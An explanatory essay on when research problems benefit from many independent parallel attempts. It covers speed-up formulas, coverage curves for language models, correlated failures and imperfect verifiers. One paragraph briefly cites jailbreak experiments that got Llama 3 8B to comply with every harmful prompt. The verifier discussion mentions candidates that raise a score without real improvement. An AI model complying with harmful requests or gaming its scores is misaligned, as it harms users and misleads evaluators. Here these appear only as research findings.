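# Which research problems can be split into independent parallel attempts

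## What it means to split a research problem

Adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, can speed up work on a problem a lot or hardly at all. The difference depends a good deal on how the problem is structured.

An engineer choosing a learning rate, the number that sets how far each step of training moves a machine learning model's weights, can train the same model with each of twenty candidate values and keep the best result. No run depends on another, so on twenty machines the sweep takes about as long as one run. By contrast, Andrew Wiles worked alone on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, and he said in *Solving Fermat*, an interview for the American television series NOVA, that his breakthroughs could not have existed without the many months of stumbling before them. Twenty mathematicians as good as Wiles, working separately from 1986, would not have finished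 in a twentieth of the time, or about four months.

### Three ways of using many workers

The sweep is an example of independent attempts. An attempt is one worker's try at a whole problem, from the start until the worker gets a result or gives up. Attempts are independent if the workers exchange no information while working. Work is search-like when one success among many separate attempts is enough and somebody can recognize that success.

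When workers divide a problem into parts, each takes a different piece, and the result needs all the pieces. The remaining arrangement is a single sustained line, in which one worker, or a group small enough to share everything, works on the problem from beginning to end. It suits deep work, where most steps cannot begin until somebody has understood the earlier ones.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Before Wiles proved it, a doubter could have set a thousand computers searching for a counterexample in different places. A single counterexample, which anyone could confirm by multiplication, would have settled the question. Someone who wanted to rule out every solution up to a bound of, say, four million could have run the same calculations on the same machines, but would have needed every computer to finish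 its block of cases. Neither search could have proved the theorem, because it covers infinitely many cases, so Wiles needed an argument.

The mathematician Tim Gowers made similar distinctions in a 2009 essay, which Nielsen, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, excerpts and comments on. Gowers gave two examples of problems that suit huge collaborations. One was the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof many mathematicians assembled over decades from separate papers. The other was the search for a new largest prime on thousands of idle PCs, which he called "rather different" without dwelling on the difference. He was more interested in problems that do not naturally split into subtasks, and wondered whether one, two or three people are the right number for those. He proposed an open forum where anybody could post small, half-formed ideas, hoping that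 a crowd could develop a single line of thought together. Nobody would assign the pieces in advance, and the participants would read one another's ideas, so their work would not consist of independent attempts.

People who write about AI agents tend to use "parallel" both for independent attempts and for division into parts. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, puts both "sectioning" (breaking a task into independent subtasks) and "voting" (running the same task several times) under the heading "Parallelization". Its examples of voting also differ. In one, several prompts review a piece of code and each flags any vulnerability it finds, so a single find is useful. In another, several prompts judge whether content is inappropriate, and the developer sets how many votes are required. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) also uses "parallel"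 in both senses, but advises against parallel workflows when agents must build on each other's work.

The same shift between meanings occurs in economics. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that extra research inputs speed up progress only as far as researchers can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and recombine the results. This is division into parts. Later he considers whether AI developers could parallelize fully by running every possible experiment at once and selecting the best, which is the extreme case of independent attempts. He rejects the idea because there are too many possibilities. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many to store, let alone try.

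Confusing independent attempts with division into parts matters because the two arrangements work for different reasons. Suppose ten workers independently attempt the whole problem, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If ten workers instead take one part each, with a 90% chance of success apiece, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Independent attempts take as long as the fastest success, while division takes as long as the slowest part, plus the time needed to fit the parts together.

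When two teams make independent attempts but do the same work, one team's effort is mostly wasted. As Trammell points out, a second copy of a paper describing the same algorithm adds nothing to the first. When a problem is divided into parts, the bigger problem is that the parts depend on each other, so the people working on them have to communicate. The usual reference for this is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), by the software engineer Fred Brooks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, takes from Brooks the rule that communication overhead grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred people form 4,950. People working on independent attempts avoid this overhead because they do not communicate with each other.

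### Work, elapsed time and serial depth

Total work is the sum of the hours each worker spends, and elapsed time is how long the whole job takes from start to finish. If each of the 20 runs in the learning-rate sweep takes five hours, the sweep uses 100 machine-hours on either one machine or 20, but the elapsed time falls from 100 hours to five. The speed-up is the time one worker needs divided by the time n workers need, which is 20 here.

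Few problems can be split with so little extra work. When twenty workers attempt the same problem and all stop at the first success, the other nineteen attempts are extra work done to get the answer sooner. Someone who pays for the work by the hour and someone who needs the answer by spring can reasonably disagree about whether the time saved was worth it.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the classic bound on speed-up in 1967. Let s be the share of a job that has to run in sequence, and let n workers divide the rest evenly with no overhead. If one worker needs one unit of time, n workers need s + (1 − s)/n, and so

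speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

The speed-up stays below 1/s however large n becomes. When s is 10%, the speed-up is 5.3 with ten workers and 9.9 with a thousand, and it never reaches 10. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper about problems that resist parallel computation, treats this limit as a hard upper bound. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, the novelty of a task corresponds to s.

John Gustafson countered in 1988 that people can use extra processors to take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. An engineer with a thousand machines may try a thousand settings when twenty would have been enough, and get a better model on the same day. This doesn't help someone waiting for one particular answer. Amdahl's formula describes dividing one fixed procedure, whereas running independent attempts doesn't shorten any of them and only improves the odds that one will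 be short.

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Adding workers does not shorten it. A project with 1,000 days of work and a 50-day chain can be sped up at most 20-fold. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI experiments have serial depth too. More hardware lets a developer run more of them at once, but some computations in each training run depend on earlier ones, so shortening a run takes something like faster chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the longest current training runs at three months or more.

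A builder can work out the serial depth of a house from its plans. Nobody can do this for an unsolved research problem, because the steps to a solution aren't yet known, and a different method may need a much shorter chain of steps. Wiles told NOVA that even when he believed he was on the right track, the methods he needed might have been a hundred years away.

### Recognizing a success

A verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker, a test, a score or an expert. In the learning-rate sweep, the verifier is the model's score on data held back from training, which takes very little computation.

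Researchers who run AI models many times on the same problems usually report coverage, or pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues for a model to fix. Coverage with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250, above the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result for any system.

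An issue counts toward coverage if at least one of the sampled patches is correct, but a programmer with 250 patches and no verifier would not know which to install. Brown and colleagues therefore say that higher coverage translates directly into better performance in domains such as coding and formal proofs, where a computer can check the answers. Coverage also does not measure speed-up. In their experiment, 250 times as many samples solved about three and a half times as many issues, and when the first sample was already right, the other 249 saved no time.

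### Five questions

Whether a crowd of separate workers will get to an answer sooner depends on five things about the problem.

1. Does one success suffice? If the result needs every piece, a thousand people who each finish the same piece have not finished the job.

2. How much does luck decide how long an attempt takes? Gowers's first argument for a crowd was that solving a problem sometimes takes a lucky idea, and that with many people thinking, one of them is likelier to have it. The argument is only as good as the spread. If every competent worker needs about six years, a thousand of them also need about six years. If most would need sixty but a rare one gets there in two, a thousand workers may well include the rare one.

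3. Do attempts differ from one another? Gowers's second argument was that different people know different things, including small tricks that a person working alone might take months to find. This is separate from luck. One mathematician who tries a problem on ten occasions will have good and bad days, and on all ten will lack whatever that mathematician never learned. Trammell suggests that Einstein paired with Niels Bohr, who thought differently, might have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein.

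4. Is success cheap to check? Wiles's first version contained an error so abstract that, as he told NOVA, a mathematician would have to study that part of the manuscript for two or three months before anyone could explain it to them. A thousand rival manuscripts of that difficulty, at two months each, would take one reader more than 160 years.

5. How long is the shortest successful attempt? This is the floor under everything else. Even with unlimited machines, the learning-rate sweep takes as long as one training run.

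A favourable answer to one question does not guarantee favourable answers to the others. Fermat's Last Theorem needed only one correct proof, so on the first question it looks as much like a search problem as finding a prime does. The difficulty with having many mathematicians like Andrew Wiles attempt it independently lies mostly in the fourth and fifth questions.

### Why the number of researchers may outrun their speed

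For most of history the supply of trained researchers has grown slowly, and how many of them a problem could use was mainly a concern for managers. AI systems change this because a developer can copy them. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level AI research at running costs like today's, a single developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

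OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers, and they allow a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation leaves no capacity for customers, and one benchmark is weak evidence for how many tokens a researcher's day takes. But even if the low end of the range is a hundred times too high, there would still be 20,000 researchers.

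More hardware or cheaper models would multiply the copies again without making any one of them think faster. Later systems may well be faster and cleverer too, as Chan and colleagues expect. They also note that duplicated effort and problems that must be solved in sequence could hold back a workforce of this size. In the growth models they usually apply to automated research, economists assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell finds this implausible at such numbers, and adds that how much research can usefully run in parallel has barely been studied.

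Copying AI researchers may also work better for problems that can be divided into parts than for problems that can't. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new instances can start with identical weights and the same context, and can take over part of someone else's project without years of training. But identical weights also give the instances highly correlated biases, so a thousand copies may be a poor set of independent attempts at a problem that can't be divided.

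## When independent attempts save time

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if k attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each of k independent attempts has probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to kp while kp is well below 1, so doubling the attempts almost doubles the chance. Later attempts add less, because an earlier one has probably succeeded already. As a rule of thumb, 1/p attempts give a chance of about 63%, and 3/p give about 95%. Reaching 95% takes around 300 attempts when p is 1% and around three million when p is one in a million, and if p is zero, more attempts don't help.

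### Why an average success rate misleads

Coverage is the expected share of problems solved by at least one of k independent attempts. It equals the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the problems, where p is a problem's chance of being solved in one attempt, so it can't be calculated from the average p alone. For example, one collection of 1,000 problems might have p = 1% for every problem, while another has p = 10% for 100 problems and p = 0 for the other 900. One attempt per problem solves about ten problems in either collection, so the results don't show which collection is which. After ten attempts per problem, the totals are about 96 and 65. After a hundred, they are about 634 and 100, and further attempts on the second collection are wasted.

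In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, solves problems from the mathematics collection MATH in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar gets 61% using the model's success rate on each problem. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, however often it tries.

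Current models show a similar split. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents faulty programs to repair by editing the code and operating the running software through its screen, and checked each repair with automatic tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each of the 29 computer-game bugs in the set, starting from a fresh copy every time. It fixed 11 bugs on the first attempt (37.9% coverage), 17 within two attempts (58.6%) and 18 within three (62.1%). It fixed ten (34.5%) on all three attempts and failed all three times on eleven.

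The jump from 11 to 17 overstates the benefit of a second attempt, because the first round went unusually badly. Over all three rounds, Astra succeeded in 44 of 87 attempts (50.6%). Coverage with two attempts, averaged over every possible pair, was 59.8%. Extra attempts helped only on the eight tasks with mixed results, because most tasks were either almost certain to be solved or almost hopeless. If Astra had had a 50.6% chance on every task, three attempts would have reached 88% coverage, with three or four tasks solved every time and three or four never. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, also had eight tasks with mixed results. It gained about as much from the extra attempts (10.3 percentage points, against Astra's 11.5), although it started from 20.7%.

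These numbers are small, and many of the 29 tasks are variations on the same few games. Three failures also don't show that a model can't solve a task, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all three 73% of the time.

### How coverage grows over thousands of attempts

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, for k up to 10,000. The models they used are now far behind the best. One of them, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. The team found that the formula coverage ≈ exp(akᵇ) often fits such curves, where a and b are negative constants fitted to the data. The logarithm of coverage is then a power law in k. Under this formula, once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved falls by the same factor each time k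 grows tenfold, and b = −0.3 means that it halves.

The formula fitted some curves poorly, most obviously for mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. No model in the Pythia family solved any programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

A power law is puzzling here because the formula for one problem predicts much faster progress. With p = 1%, the chance that every attempt fails drops from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) did find this exponential decline on individual problems. They attribute the slower overall curve to the spread of success rates across problems. Easy problems are solved quickly, and a growing share of those left have a tiny p.

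If the success rate p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a collection of problems, the expected share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1/(k + 1). A tenth of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99, even though the chance of failure on each problem shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions and for positive b, the unsolved share falls as k⁻ᵇ for large k exactly when the density of problems with success rate p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero. A smaller b means that more problems are nearly impossible and progress is slower.

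This also explains an exception in experiments where researchers repeatedly tried to get AI models to comply with harmful requests. Success against one model, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law because the researchers succeeded on every prompt within their budget, so no hard prompts were left to slow the rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used the spread of success rates to forecast, from a limited number of attempts, how coverage grows. On synthetic data, their method's relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a curve directly. Iyengar modelled difficulty in a similar way on real data and found no advantage over curve fitting for coverage alone.

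When p, the chance that an attempt at a particular problem succeeds, is unknown, each failure is evidence that p is low. If all values of p between 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after k straight failures is 1/(k + 2). That is a third after one failure and less than 1% after 99. Anyone planning a thousand attempts at an open mathematical problem, such as one of Paul Erdős's, would have to keep lowering their estimate of p as the attempts failed.

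### From coverage to speed-up

Suppose every attempt takes one day and succeeds with probability p. A lone worker who keeps trying needs 1/p days on average. If n workers each make one attempt a day, the group has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of finishing on any given day, so

speed-up = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p.

If each attempt takes a day and succeeds with probability p, 100 workers are on average 63 times as fast as one when p is 1%. They are only twice as fast when p is 50%, because a lone worker needs two days on average and nobody can finish in less than one. The speed-up never exceeds 1/p, so parallel attempts save the most time on problems where a single attempt will probably fail but could succeed.

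Real attempts don't all take the same time. Computer scientists have studied this with Las Vegas algorithms, which make random choices and always give a correct answer when they stop, but take a different time on each run. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, calculated how much time people save by starting n copies and stopping at the first answer. Let T be the time one attempt needs. The fastest of n attempts is still running at time t only if all n are, so

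P(fastest > t) = P(T > t)ⁿ.

The speed-up is the average time of a single attempt divided by the average time of the fastest attempt, so it is 1 if every attempt takes the same time.

Suppose T has an exponential distribution with mean w, so that P(T > t) = exp(−t/w). A worker who has searched for 50 hours without success then has the same expected time left as one who has just started. Raising the probability to the power n gives exp(−nt/w), which is exponential with mean w/n, so n workers are n times as fast as one.

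Most research also includes some work that luck can't remove, such as learning the background, setting up an experiment or writing out a proof. Call this minimum time m, and let w be the average further wait for success. The expected time with n workers is m + w/n, and so

speed-up = (m + w) / (m + w/n).

As n grows, this approaches 1 + w/m but never exceeds it. Here are two problems that each take a lone worker 100 hours on average:

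| Workers | m = 10, w = 90: hours | Speed-up | m = 60, w = 40: hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 60.4 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 60 | 1.7 |

The total labour is nm + w hours, so each additional worker adds m hours. With ten workers, the total is 190 hours on the first problem and 640 on the second. A group of w/m workers, which is nine people on the first problem, gets exactly half of the greatest possible speed-up. Beyond that, each new worker increases the speed-up by less than the one before but still adds m hours of labour.

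This formula is algebraically the same as Amdahl's, with m/(m + w) as the fraction of the job that must run in sequence. Here, though, every worker goes through the minimum separately.

### Measured speed-ups

Truchet and colleagues tested their predictions on three puzzles, using a program that starts from a random arrangement and repairs it step by step. For the magic square, the program had to place the numbers from 1 to 40,000 in a 200 × 200 grid so that all rows, columns and main diagonals had the same sum. For the all-interval puzzle, it had to order 700 notes so that no interval between neighbours repeated. For the Costas array, a pattern that engineers developed for sonar and radar, it had to place one mark in each row and column of a grid so that no two pairs of marks were separated by the same distance in the same direction.

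Researchers ran a program about 650 times on each of several puzzles, using a single processor core. They fitted a distribution to the number of steps each run took and used it to predict the speed-up with more cores.

| Puzzle | Shortest run (steps) | Average run (steps) | Speed-up on 16 cores | Speed-up on 256 cores | Prediction for 256 cores | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6,210 | 443,969 | 16.6 | 45.0 | 39.7 | 71.5 |
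| All-interval | 1,217 | 110,393 | 12.8 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 90.7 |
| Costas array | 321,361 | 183,428,617 | 15.8 | 290.5 | 256 | none |

On 16 cores, the three puzzles have similar speedups. On 256 cores, two of them run less than 50 times as fast as on one core, while the Costas search runs more than 256 times as fast. The excess over 256 is about what chance would produce, since each measured figure is an average of only 50 runs. The predictions, based only on single-core runs, were too optimistic for the all-interval puzzle but roughly right overall.

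The predicted limits are the average run divided by the shortest run, but the shortest run in a sample may not be a true minimum. In 638 draws from an exponential distribution with no minimum, the shortest would be about 1/638 of the average. Truchet and colleagues ran the Costas search 638 times, so with no minimum its shortest run would be about 287,000 steps, which is close to the 321,361 they observed. Their data therefore show no sign of a minimum, and they cite another experiment in which the speed-up stayed proportional to the number of cores up to 8,192. In the all-interval puzzle, the shortest run was about eight times as long as would be expected with no minimum. Somebody estimating m for a research problem would have data from far fewer attempts, often none.

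### Many short attempts or one long one

A developer with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, studied this choice on 57 olympiad problems, with a budget of eight blocks of 200,000 tokens. They divide a proof into discovery, in which the model finds a workable strategy, and execution, in which it turns the strategy into a full proof.

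If each block gives the model the same independent chance q of finding a strategy, and the model can always finish the proof in the block where it finds one, then how the developer splits the budget doesn't affect the chance of success. That chance is 1 − (1 − q)⁸ for both one attempt of eight blocks and eight attempts of one block. The eight attempts take an eighth of the time when run in parallel.

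Short attempts do worse when execution takes longer. Suppose each block gives a 5% chance of finding a strategy, and the proof then needs one more block. A single eight-block attempt has seven chances to find a strategy in time to finish the proof, and succeeds 30% of the time. Four two-block attempts have one such chance each, and at least one succeeds 19% of the time. Eight one-block attempts never succeed. Hasan and colleagues prove that a single long attempt is the best use of the budget when strategies are rare enough and one block isn't always enough for execution.

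In a test of execution alone, models received a correct strategy in at most 25 words. With this hint, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight, so it had little to gain from more execution time. When GPT-5.5 had no hint, the simple formula for repeated chances predicted its results well. For Claude Opus 4.8 working in one long attempt, the same formula was typically off by about 7 solved proofs out of 171. Allowing for slower execution cut the error to about 3. Two models can therefore need different splits of the same budget on the same problems.

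### When some attempts get stuck

In some searches, very long runs are much more common than an exponential distribution would predict. Mathematicians call such distributions heavy-tailed. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, reported what they believed was the first example of one in a purely computational setting. When a program makes choices and backtracks on reaching a contradiction, a bad early choice can leave it searching a huge region that contains no solution.

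Suppose the chance that an attempt lasts longer than t hours is 1/t, for any t above one hour. Half of all attempts finish within two hours, but the average is infinite because rare, extremely long attempts dominate it. With two independent workers, the chance that both are still going after t hours is 1/t², and the average time to the first success is two hours. With ten workers, that average is about 67 minutes.

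This speed-up is infinite only because the group is compared with a worker who never abandons an attempt. If a lone worker abandons every attempt after three hours and starts again with new random choices, the average time falls to about 3.1 hours, and ten workers are less than three times as fast. Gomes and colleagues found that random restarts could effectively remove heavy tails, and Wörz and Lorenz later proved that restarts help a class of algorithms with long-tailed running times. Luby and Ertel (1994), in *Optimal Parallelization of Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied restart strategies for many processors working at once. Restarts don't shorten a search without memory, and they lengthen a search if every new start requires a long minimum time m.

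Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) found in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that a noticeable share of backtracking runs on harder problems succeed unusually quickly, which makes parallel attempts more useful.

### Attempts that fail together

Workers who exchange no messages can still fail for the same reason if they learned from the same material or begin with the same idea. Suppose every worker starts with the same approach, which has a 30% chance of suiting the problem. If it does, each worker has a 50% chance of carrying it through. A single attempt therefore succeeds 15% of the time. Ten fully independent attempts with that success rate would have about an 80% chance of producing at least one success, but these ten have just under a 30% chance, and adding more workers cannot raise it above 30%.

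One way to measure the loss is an effective number of attempts, meaning the number of independent attempts, all at the average success rate, that would give the same coverage. If the average success rate is p and the coverage is C, the effective number is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

In this example, ten attempts are worth 2.2. Llama's ten attempts at the MATH problems were worth 3.0, and Astra's three attempts at the game bugs were worth 1.4. In the collection where nine problems in ten are impossible, no number of attempts is worth more than about 10.5.

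The effective number reflects both differences in difficulty between problems and approaches shared between workers, and a coverage curve alone doesn't separate the two. *EconProver* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared approaches directly. It sampled up to 512 attempts per theorem from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes formal proofs, and counted the distinct short sequences in the first 20 tokens of each attempt. It reports that the opening largely determined how the rest of the proof went. Going from 8 to 32 attempts added 6.1 percentage points to the success rate, but going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6, and the success rate closely followed the variety of openings.

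Li and colleagues conclude that many of the later attempts were redundant. They may be right, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Success and variety both rise with the number of attempts whatever the cause, and even fully independent attempts would show diminishing returns once only hard theorems were left. In another set of runs, going from 64 to 128 attempts still added 1.1 points.

Giving some of the attempts to a different model may not help, because it may get stuck on the same problems. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B, from a different developer, and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates on individual MATH problems. Replacing a few of one model's attempts with another's raises coverage only if the second model does better on the problems that the first still fails. Even a weaker model can do this. For example, if one model solves the same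 60 problems out of 100 however many attempts it makes, and a weaker one always solves 20 of the other 40, one attempt by each solves 80.

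## Why many attempts need a cheap and reliable check

Ten thousand attempts at a problem can produce ten thousand candidate answers, most of them wrong, so a check is needed to pick out a right one. If checking an answer takes as much work as producing it, checking every answer doubles the total work. If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts will let more wrong answers through. The number of attempts worth making therefore depends on how much work the check takes and how reliable it is, as well as on each attempt's chance of success.

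### False results among rare successes

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 candidates are right, and the verifier accepts all 10. If it also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about 100 wrong candidates pass too, and a random choice among the accepted candidates is right only 9% of the time. If it accepts 0.01% of the wrong ones, about one passes, and a random choice is right 91% of the time.

Making ten times as many attempts doesn't improve the odds, because it produces ten times as many false results along with the right ones. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Iyengar proves that if someone picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of getting a right one rises with the number of attempts towards

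ceiling = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

When successes are rare, the ceiling is above 50% only if f is smaller than about tp. If one attempt in a million solves a problem, the verifier therefore needs to pass fewer than one in a million wrong answers. Parallel attempts could also save the most time on problems where successes are this rare.

False acceptances do less harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar shows that, with N attempts and a false acceptance rate of f, they reduce the chance of getting a right answer by at most Nf. With ten attempts and f = 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

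Checking also takes time. If each candidate has probability p of being right, checkers go through an average of 1/p candidates to find a right one. With m checkers sharing the work and each check taking time v, this takes roughly v/(pm), however many workers are making attempts. When p is 1%, one expert who needs a day per candidate will take about 100 days, while a program that needs a minute per candidate will take about 100 minutes.

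A problem has a generator–verifier gap if its solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Filling a 200 × 200 magic square is an example. Truchet and colleagues' program needed hundreds of thousands of steps to do it, but anyone with a spreadsheet can check the result by adding up the 402 rows, columns and diagonals and confirming that no number repeats.

### Kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What it examines | Cost of one check | How a wrong result passes |
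|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Usually seconds or minutes of computing | The formal statement differs from the intended one, or the checker has a bug |
| Executable test | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Seconds to hours of computing | The fault appears only on other inputs |
| Numerical score | Measured performance, such as accuracy on held-out data | Anything up to a long experiment | Luck, or a way to raise the score without better performance |
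| AI judge | A written argument or piece of code | One or more runs of a model | The mistake looks plausible to the model |
| Human expert | The argument, its meaning and its novelty | Hours to months of skilled work | The reader misses a gap or doesn't know the relevant literature |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) treat proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer. They count AI judges and unit tests (short programs that run code on chosen inputs) as imperfect. They are less worried about verifiers that reject right answers, because more attempts can make up for those rejections but not for wrong answers that pass. If a verifier rejects half of the right answers at random, twice as many attempts produce as many accepted right answers as if it had rejected none.

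An AI system can be much better at writing proofs than at judging them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

Using several AI judges removes fewer false results than using independent checks would, because AI judges make many of the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to problems in MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If their mistakes were independent, two judges that each accept 1% of wrong answers would together accept 0.01%, which would cut the 100 false results to about one.

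*VStress* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) simulated the effect by inserting errors into correct verdicts. When 35% of verdicts were wrong, a majority vote of five raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong items, from 66% to 77%. This gain shrank to zero as the inserted errors became more alike. When 65% of verdicts were wrong, voting reduced accuracy from 36% to 24%. Because the errors were artificial, these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often real judges err on the same items.

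### Picking the highest score

Many searches have no pass mark, and the researcher keeps the candidate with the highest score. The highest of many scores tends to be high partly by luck. Suppose an engineer tests settings that are all equally good, and chance moves each measured accuracy by about half a percentage point (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). The best of 20 scores will be 0.9 points too high on average, and the best of 1,000 will be 1.6 points too high. The engineer has overfitted the score and needs to measure the winner again on fresh data to learn how good it is.

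In this example the winner is no worse than the others, but more attempts can make the choice worse if some candidates score high for the wrong reason. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program and gets a perfect score. Ten attempts have about a 1% chance of producing such a candidate. Ten thousand attempts will produce about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win. Iyengar proves that, as the number of attempts grows, the chance that the top-scoring candidate is right approaches the share of right answers among the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

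*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* documents this kind of decline in two small language models. A verifier scored their partial solutions, and the search continued the highest-scoring ones. With few samples, this guided search worked better than independent attempts. As the number of samples grew, its advantage shrank and it eventually did worse, because the verifier ranked some wrong lines of reasoning above right ones.

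### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of imperfect tests on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They had language models write up to hundreds of solutions to each task, accepted those that passed the original unit tests, and then checked the accepted ones against a larger, hidden set of tests. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Some models' accepted solutions were right less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, then a leading model, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

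They also calculated the best number of attempts when a correct program earned 1 point and a faulty program that passed the tests carried a penalty of between 0 and 8 points. Even with free computing, the best number was often below ten, and it could be zero for weak models when the penalty was high. Models tend to solve easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be faulty.

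The figure of ten isn't a reliable estimate for current systems, because the models in these experiments are out of date and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The ceiling still applies, but it is higher for better models because they produce right answers more often.

With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98% of MATH problems at least once, but its most common answer was right on only about 43% of them. A developer with a fixed budget could pay for more attempts, a second model or more checks. Iyengar's 2026 method for dividing the budget estimates success rates and verifier errors from a small sample of tasks with known answers, then chooses the split with the highest predicted success. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best split in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least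 2.5 points in some setting.

Iyengar found that additional votes from AI judges made accepted answers less likely to be right on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This happens when the extra votes increase acceptance of wrong answers by a larger proportion than acceptance of right ones. For example, if a majority vote raises the share of right answers accepted from 80% to 88%, and the share of wrong answers accepted from 20% to 30%, right acceptances grow by a tenth and wrong ones by a half.

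The method needs a sample with known answers, which an unsolved problem doesn't provide. A researcher could use similar solved problems, but a verifier that works well on those may be worse at judging unfamiliar arguments.

### Seven hundred conjectures

A Google DeepMind study from January 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, showed how much checking a large search of open problems can require. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini on 700 conjectures marked "Open" in Thomas Bloom's online database of Paul Erdős's problems. An AI verifier filtered the results before people graded them.

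| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Conjectures marked open | 700 |
| Candidate solutions that passed the AI check | 212 |
| Candidates that people could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct in a meaningful sense | 13 |
| Apparently new and found by the AI alone | 5 |

The other 137 graded candidates were flawed. If Gemini produced one wrong solution for each of the 488 conjectures that dropped out at the AI check, the verifier accepted about 22% of the wrong solutions it examined. A verifier that accepted 1% of them would have passed about six. The filter saved a lot of reading, but people still had to examine about 16 candidates for each meaningful result.

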